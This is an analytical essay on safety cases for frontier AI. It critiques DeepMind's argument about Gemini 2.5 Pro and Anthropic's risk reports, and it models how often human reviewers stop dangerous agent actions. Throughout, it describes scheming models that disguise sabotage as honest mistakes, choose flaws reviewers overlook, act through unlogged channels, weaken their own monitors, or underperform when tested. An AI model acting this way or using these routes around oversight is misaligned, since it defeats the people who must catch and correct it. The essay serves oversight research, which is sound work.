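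The argument has two parts. The first is that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth equal to that of the most skilled people, and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of itself and its surroundings. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. DeepMind supported this second claim with five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness.

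The first branch sets a high threshold for stealth because of human oversight. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company. If the company watches its AI systems at least as closely, a model would need comparable skill to get away with sabotage.

This was a reasonable place to start because it let DeepMind avoid the much harder task of proving what a model's goals are. DeepMind also published its tests and listed serious doubts about its own argument. A model might act faster than people can follow, have more opportunities to do harm than any employee, or write code that no reviewer understands. People might review large volumes of AI-written code less thoroughly, and the company might cut back on oversight to save money. DeepMind still expected the case to hold in the near future.

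### What the outside reviewers found

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim at the start and could comment on a draft at the end. Each reviewer first read the case alone, so that the others' opinions would not influence them. The team then checked every step of the argument, worked out how the model might cause harm, and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the conclusion does not follow. They set out to show that the system was unsafe because people who write a safety case tend to look for support for its conclusion, and the reviewers wanted to offset this.

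DeepMind's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In one counter-case, the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph containing the analogy with employees. The paper also does not specify who reviews the model's work, who can approve it, how fast they can intervene or how they would shut the model down. It is also unclear whether "internal deployment" means Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

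Barrett and colleagues also dispute the history. Two software errors caused large losses without requiring any stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a mistaken software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

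These examples are weaker evidence than they seem because both were accidents, whereas DeepMind was concerned with deliberate sabotage. Knight Capital's loss also falls short of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Accidents are still relevant, because if a harmful change can pass review when nobody is trying to hide it, a scheming model might only need to make its sabotage look like an honest mistake.

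The analogy has other weaknesses. AI agents work faster than employees and can produce more than people have time to read. Copies of a model have the same weights, so they are more likely than employees to share a fault. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection between 35 and 56 per cent of the time. A model may also write parts of the monitors and logs that the company uses to oversee it, so a flaw in the model could weaken the safeguard against that flaw.

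None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it decided to deploy the model or had meant it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard that a deployment decision requires. A research paper does much of what it should by listing the defeaters of its own argument, but a safety case used to justify deployment would also have to answer them. Answering the ones about oversight requires measurements.

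### A claim that someone could test

A safety case could claim that, in deployment D, reviewers stop at least a share s of dangerous actions of type T before those actions cause harm. This is better than claiming that "default oversight is sufficient", which is too vague to measure. D might be 200 engineers using one version of a coding agent on a company's servers, and T might be changes that switch off security logs. For the claim to hold, enough of these actions must reach a reviewer who notices the flaw, judges it dangerous and intervenes in time. Reviewers also have to keep doing this for as long as the developer relies on the claim.

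| Link | Evidence that would support it | Defeater that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Testers plant actions in every tool the agent can use and count how many reach a reviewer | The agent can act through a channel that nobody logs |
| Detection | Reviewers notice planted flaws at their normal pace and workload | The planted flaws were easier to see than real ones |
| Judgement | Reviewers recognise the danger when someone points to the flawed passage | Real flaws require expertise that the reviewers lack |
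| Timely intervention | Drills measure the time from an action's start to a safe halt | The agent can do the damage before anyone opens the alert |
| Persistence | Repeated tests give similar results over several months | The developer has replaced the model since the last test |

If 80 per cent of dangerous actions reach a reviewer, reviewers catch 50 per cent of those, and 90 per cent of their interventions come in time, then oversight stops 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 36 per cent, of dangerous actions. The catch rate combines detection and judgement. For example, reviewers might notice 62.5 per cent of the dangerous actions that reach them and correctly judge 80 per cent of those they notice. Of 100 dangerous actions, 80 would then reach reviewers, who would notice 50, correctly judge 40 and stop 36 in time.

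| Link | Actions still on course to be stopped | Share stopped if this link never failed |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | 80 | 45% |
| Detection | 50 | 58% |
| Judgement | 40 | 45% |
| Timely intervention | 36 | 40% |

Detection limits the claim most. Even perfect detection and judgement together would raise the share stopped to only 72 per cent, because 28 of the 100 actions would still bypass the reviewers or do their damage before the reviewers could stop them. A developer that wanted to claim 75 per cent would also have to improve routing or speed.

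The figures in the last column hold only if changing one link leaves the others as they were. If the 20 actions that never reach a reviewer are harder to recognise than the rest, sending them to reviewers would stop fewer than nine more. The 36 per cent figure applies only to the period of the test. If the catch rate fell from 50 to 35 per cent over six months, the share stopped would fall to about 25 per cent.

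### How many planted actions a higher figure needs

To claim that reviewers stop at least 60 per cent of errors, with the figures for routing and timing still at 80 and 90 per cent, the developer must show a catch rate of at least 0.6/(0.8 × 0.9), or about 83 per cent. Reviewers would need to catch at least 90 of 100 planted errors to support this with 95 per cent confidence. A team with a true catch rate of 90 per cent would have only a 58 per cent chance of passing that test, and it would take about 170 planted errors to raise the chance to 80 per cent.

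This calculation treats the figures for routing and timing as exact, although they are estimates too. The developer could test oversight more directly by planting harmless imitations of dangerous actions before routing and counting how many of them the reviewers stop. If the reviewers stopped 36 out of 100, the developer could claim with 95 per cent confidence that they stop at least 28 per cent. Because the test would cover every link together, the developer would not have to assume that the links are independent. A low score would not show which link failed, so the developer should also record how far each action got.

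Supporting a claim of a high detection rate requires reviewers to catch nearly all of a large number of planted actions, as the rule of three implies. The table gives the number needed for 95 per cent confidence.

| Claimed share stopped | If reviewers stop every one | If one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |
| At least 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

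According to Barrett and colleagues, a system that could cause severe harm typically needs a failure probability of around one in a billion, and no known method can establish this through black-box testing alone. Establishing it for human reviewers would require them to catch about three billion planted actions without a miss. A frontier safety case therefore cannot rest on human review alone. It can include review as one of several safeguards, provided that it gives a measured figure for what review adds once the others have been applied.

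### How nuclear power and air traffic control argue about people

The model claim above follows the approach of human reliability analysis, which developed largely in the nuclear industry. Analysts divide an operator's task into steps and estimate the probability of an error at each. They adjust these estimates for conditions such as stress, time pressure and training, then combine them into a probability that the whole task fails.

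One of the oldest methods, which Swain and Guttmann published for the US nuclear regulator in 1983, also allows for colleagues' influence on each other. Suppose a second checker working alone would miss a share N of errors. If she is highly dependent on the first checker, the method assumes that she misses (1 + N)/2 of the errors the first missed. Two independent reviewers who each miss half of all flaws would together catch 75 per cent. With high dependence, the second would miss 75 per cent of the flaws the first missed, and together they would catch only 62.5 per cent. In the model claim, adding a highly dependent second reviewer would raise the share stopped from 36 to 45 per cent, whereas an independent one would raise it to 54 per cent.

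Simulators provide some of the data. Nuclear operators train in replicas of their control rooms, where instructors introduce faults and can time the crew's response. Air traffic organisations test new procedures by having controllers handle simulated traffic, and count how often two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. In both cases the simulator supplies the ground truth. An AI developer could similarly plant dangerous actions in recorded agent sessions, replay the sessions to supervisors, and time how long they take to stop each action.

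The comparison has limits, because a scheming model might choose the actions its operators are least likely to notice, which a faulty valve cannot do. Lee and colleagues point out that traditional safety cases also depend on systems being built to a precise specification and staying much the same until the next design change. But developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it, and a company that builds on someone else's model may receive an update without notice. According to Barrett and colleagues, operators in aviation, rail and nuclear energy keep a safety case up to date throughout a system's life. Such updates are even more necessary for an AI system that changes every few months.

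### From planted errors to hidden ones

The hardest step in the argument is inferring how reviewers would do against a capable model that was hiding something from how they do on planted or accidental errors. Suppose dangerous actions come in two equally common kinds, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the first kind and 10 per cent of the second. A test with equal numbers of each would show a catch rate of 50 per cent. If a model took only actions of the second kind, reviewers would catch 10 per cent, and the share stopped would fall from 36 to about 7 per cent. This drop would come entirely from the change in the mix of actions, even though the reviewers were as good as before and the original test was accurate for the actions it sampled.

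The model would not even have to plan this, because training on human feedback tends to leave the flaws that people overlook.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a ratio, ρ, that can express how large this problem is:

ρ = share of the AI's own flaws that the reviewer misses / share of independently planted flaws that the reviewer misses

A value of 1 means planted errors are a fair guide. In the example of the two kinds of action, ρ is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. The paper introduces the ratio mainly for AI systems that check other AI systems, which may have the same blind spots because they learned from similar data. The ratio applies equally to people, who may adopt the AI's assumptions if they read its explanation before forming their own view.

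To calculate ρ, someone must know which of the AI's outputs are flawed. This is possible for ordinary bugs that are discovered later, but the most important flaws are those that nobody has found. A value close to 1 for known bugs would show that the planted errors resembled those bugs, but it would provide little evidence about flaws the AI deliberately concealed.

A developer can narrow the gap by having a strong model hide flaws in a controlled setting, where a separate team knows what the flaws are. The trend across successive models may then be more informative than any single result. Suppose reviewers catch 70 per cent of the flaws hidden by one model, 60 per cent by its successor and 45 per cent by the next. Claiming 45 per cent for a fourth model would be unwise because the rate is falling, and claiming the average of about 58 per cent would be worse. Even steady results would leave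 some doubt, because a model instructed to hide flaws may put less effort into it than a model hiding them for its own reasons, or may use different methods.

Barrett and colleagues raise the equivalent problem for DeepMind's stealth tests. They thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on the test tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack that ability in real use. A model that detects it is being tested may also deliberately underperform. The same doubt applies to tests of reviewers where a model is supposed to hide flaws as well as it can.

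Reviewers may miss a visible flaw because they overlook it or because they lack the expertise to recognise it. A simple experiment can distinguish these causes. Half of the reviewers receive the output as usual. The other half get unlimited time and a copy in which the flawed passage and a few sound ones are marked for close attention. If the second group catches many more flaws, the main problem is finding them, and better displays or a lighter workload could help. If it does hardly better, the reviewers cannot judge the marked passages, and more time will not help.

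Researchers are looking for ways to help people judge work they could not do themselves, such as having another AI criticise it or dividing it into parts that are easier to check. A safety case could count the benefit of such help only to the extent that it raises the catch rate on hidden flaws. An AI critic that shares the first model's blind spots might raise the catch rate on planted errors without helping people catch the flaws that matter.

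### When experts disagree about what is right

All these tests need ground truth, which is hardest to obtain when the work is research. A model could undermine safety research by proposing weak experiments, without writing any dangerous code. Reviewers would then have to recognise that a proposal was worse than it should be. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) shows how difficult it can be even to establish which of two proposals is better.

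Ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored 135 research proposals written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. After discussion, the preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence matched those of people outside the discussion 68 per cent of the time.

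Baig and colleagues' final set kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimated that other researchers would agree on which proposal should score higher 77 per cent of the time. This estimate is probably slightly too low because it combines scores from different researchers, who had often scored only one of the two proposals in a pair. Agreement was 83 per cent where another researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs.

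Agreement of 77 per cent does not mean that the labels are 77 per cent accurate. Suppose that each pair has a right answer, that the person who supplied the label and the person checking it are each right with probability a, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.77,

which gives an a of about 0.87. A perfect reviewer would then match only 87 per cent of the labels, and the test would record the other 13 per cent as her mistakes. If researchers share misconceptions, the labels could be less accurate than this while agreement stayed the same. The labels alone cannot show which is the case.

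A developer therefore could not use such labels to support a claim that reviewers recognise 95 per cent of bad proposals. It would have to wait until someone had run the experiments, or use proposals with a planted flaw, such as a missing control group. Waiting is slow, and planted flaws measure how well people spot definite mistakes rather than how well they judge quality.

The 92 pairs are also the clearer cases, because the selection excluded pairs where the first researcher was unsure or thought the proposals nearly equal. Ground truth would be even weaker for the excluded pairs. The problem is smaller for code, because running a program can often settle whether a flaw is real. A safety case should therefore make separate claims about different types of work. Evidence that reviewers catch 80 per cent of planted bugs does not show whether they would notice a research programme going in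 the wrong direction without obvious signs.

### Human review in Anthropic's risk reports

In its risk reports, Anthropic attempts this kind of argument for real models. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. The February 2026 report lists informal monitoring by staff during their ordinary work as a safeguard, along with automated monitoring and checks on code changes. Anthropic's April update on the model Claude Mythos Preview lists AI-assisted review of code changes as a way to block harmful actions.

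In these arrangements, people usually see only what software has selected for them. In the August 2026 report, about half of the text that Anthropic's agent software processed internally passed at some point through a monitor that reads both requests and responses. After a second stage of filtering, researchers read about 50 agent sessions a week. Even if they recognised every dangerous session among the 50, their perfect catch rate would not show how many dangerous sessions the filters had discarded. A claim about the reviewers therefore depends on a separate claim about which sessions the filters send them.

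In the same report, Anthropic disclosed a serious routing failure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people at outside vendors and elsewhere had access to the platforms on which they rated the company's models. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off both logging and the filters that block help with biological weapons. In the report's words, the traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Because none of these exchanges reached review, the reviewers' skill made no difference.

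Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read the raw transcripts of everything users had sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, and all but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read the 62 and a sample of 30 others and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about those months only to the extent that the model flagged the right conversations. But the February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, and Anthropic says the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems exist elsewhere.

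The August report also argues that a model would probably have to attempt something harmful many times, that many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors them, and that the company would then detect at least one. With the figures in the model claim, reviewers detect 40 per cent of attempts (0.8 × 0.5), whether in time or not. They would detect at least one of five independent attempts with a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 per cent.

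But attempts by the same model are unlikely to be independent. If all five were of a kind that reviewers catch 8 per cent of the time, the probability of detecting at least one would be 1 − 0.92⁵, or 34 per cent. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also doubts the argument, because a serious attempt might not look different from the minor misbehaviour that staff already see and tolerate. He adds that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and that the company noticed only when it searched its old records.

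In August, Anthropic raised its overall estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after several incidents. The change was sensible, but neither term gives a value for s or shows how much of the estimate depends on human oversight.

Outside reviewers can help show where the evidence is weak. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. But METR thought the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish this, and relied partly on its own tests. An inadequate safety case matters even when its conclusion is correct, because the same argument may be reused for a more dangerous model. METR also reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. This is closer to the exchange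 between developer and critic that Barrett and colleagues recommend than the single round they carried out with DeepMind.

### Indicators that oversight is still working

A developer cannot run a full experiment every week, so it also needs indicators it can track day to day. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists seven conditions for effective human review, each with an indicator.

| Condition | Indicator | Link it bears on |
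|---|---|---|
| Competence | Catch rate on planted faults without AI help | Judgement |
| Enough time | Typical review time compared with the time available, and length of the queue | Detection |
| Information | Decision records with missing details | Detection and judgement |
| Judgement before seeing the AI's verdict | Share of decisions with a view recorded beforehand, and how often it differs from the AI's | Judgement |
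| Vigilance | Catch rate on planted faults over time, and override rate compared with the AI's known error rate | Detection and persistence |
| Independence from the team that builds the AI | Reporting lines and conflicts of interest | Judgement |
| Power to halt | Time to halt in drills | Timely intervention |

The catch rates and the halting drills measure performance directly. The other indicators are more useful as warnings. For example, a reviewer who never overrides an AI that is wrong in 5 per cent of cases is not catching its errors.

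None of the seven indicators measures whether dangerous actions reach a reviewer. All seven could have looked excellent at Anthropic during the eleven months when its rating platforms passed nothing on for review. A developer should therefore add an eighth indicator, the share of actions planted at the source that reach a reviewer's queue, and measure it separately for each tool and platform.

The paper also predicts that when there is too much to review, people will catch more by thoroughly auditing a sample of limited, reversible actions than by approving every action. This is plausible, but the paper presents it as a hypothesis and reports no experiment. An audit after the event would be too late for irreversible actions.

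### When the claim should lapse

The share of actions that human overseers stop in a test applies to the conditions of that test. A safety case should therefore state in advance which changes to those conditions would void the claim until someone repeats the test.

| Change | Reason for doubt | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or a major update | It makes different mistakes and may hide them better | Catch rate on its own errors and on hidden ones |
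| More outputs per reviewer than in the test | Less time for each | Catch rate at the new volume |
| A new tool or wider permissions | The agent may bypass review or do damage faster | Routing and time to halt |
| Many new reviewers, or less practice without AI | Different or declining expertise | Catch rate without AI help |
| A serious incident that review missed | At least one link is weaker than the developer thought | The link that failed, after a search for similar cases |
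| A falling catch rate | Fatigue, habit or harder flaws | The catch rate, then its cause |

DeepMind expected its case to cover immediate successors of Gemini 2.5 Pro within four months. Barrett and colleagues object that this limit is not tied to anything measurable. They add that a developer spends those months trying to improve some of the abilities it claimed the model lacked, since planning and an understanding of its situation also make a model more useful. A time limit is still worth having in case nobody notices one of the other changes, but it should not be the only condition.

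Testing a new model before its release may also be too early. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before letting more of its staff use the model as an agent. The most concerning behaviour appeared only after that review, in monitored internal use. The institute therefore recommends regularly deciding whether to renew permission to use a model, based on what monitoring has found. For the model claim, this would mean starting with few users and limited permissions, and repeating the tests of reviewers each time before expanding either.

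The developer needs a numerical threshold for deciding that the catch rate has fallen, because monthly results vary by chance. Suppose the claim assumes a catch rate of 50 per cent, and the developer plants 50 errors a month. If it voids the claim whenever reviewers catch 18 or fewer, a team whose true rate is still 50 per cent would fail in about 3 per cent of months, or at least once in about a third of years. If the true rate fell to 35 per cent, the developer would detect the decline within one month 62 per cent of the time and within two months 86 per cent of the time. A higher threshold would detect a decline sooner but cause more false alarms, so the developer should base the threshold on how much harm two months of weaker review could do.

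Voiding the claim also has to have consequences. A safety case could state that the agent loses permission to take actions of type T when the claim is voided, and regains it only after reviewers pass a new test. Someone outside the team that needs the agent's work should decide when the agent loses and regains permission, because reviewers are most likely to be overloaded when the team depends on the agent most.
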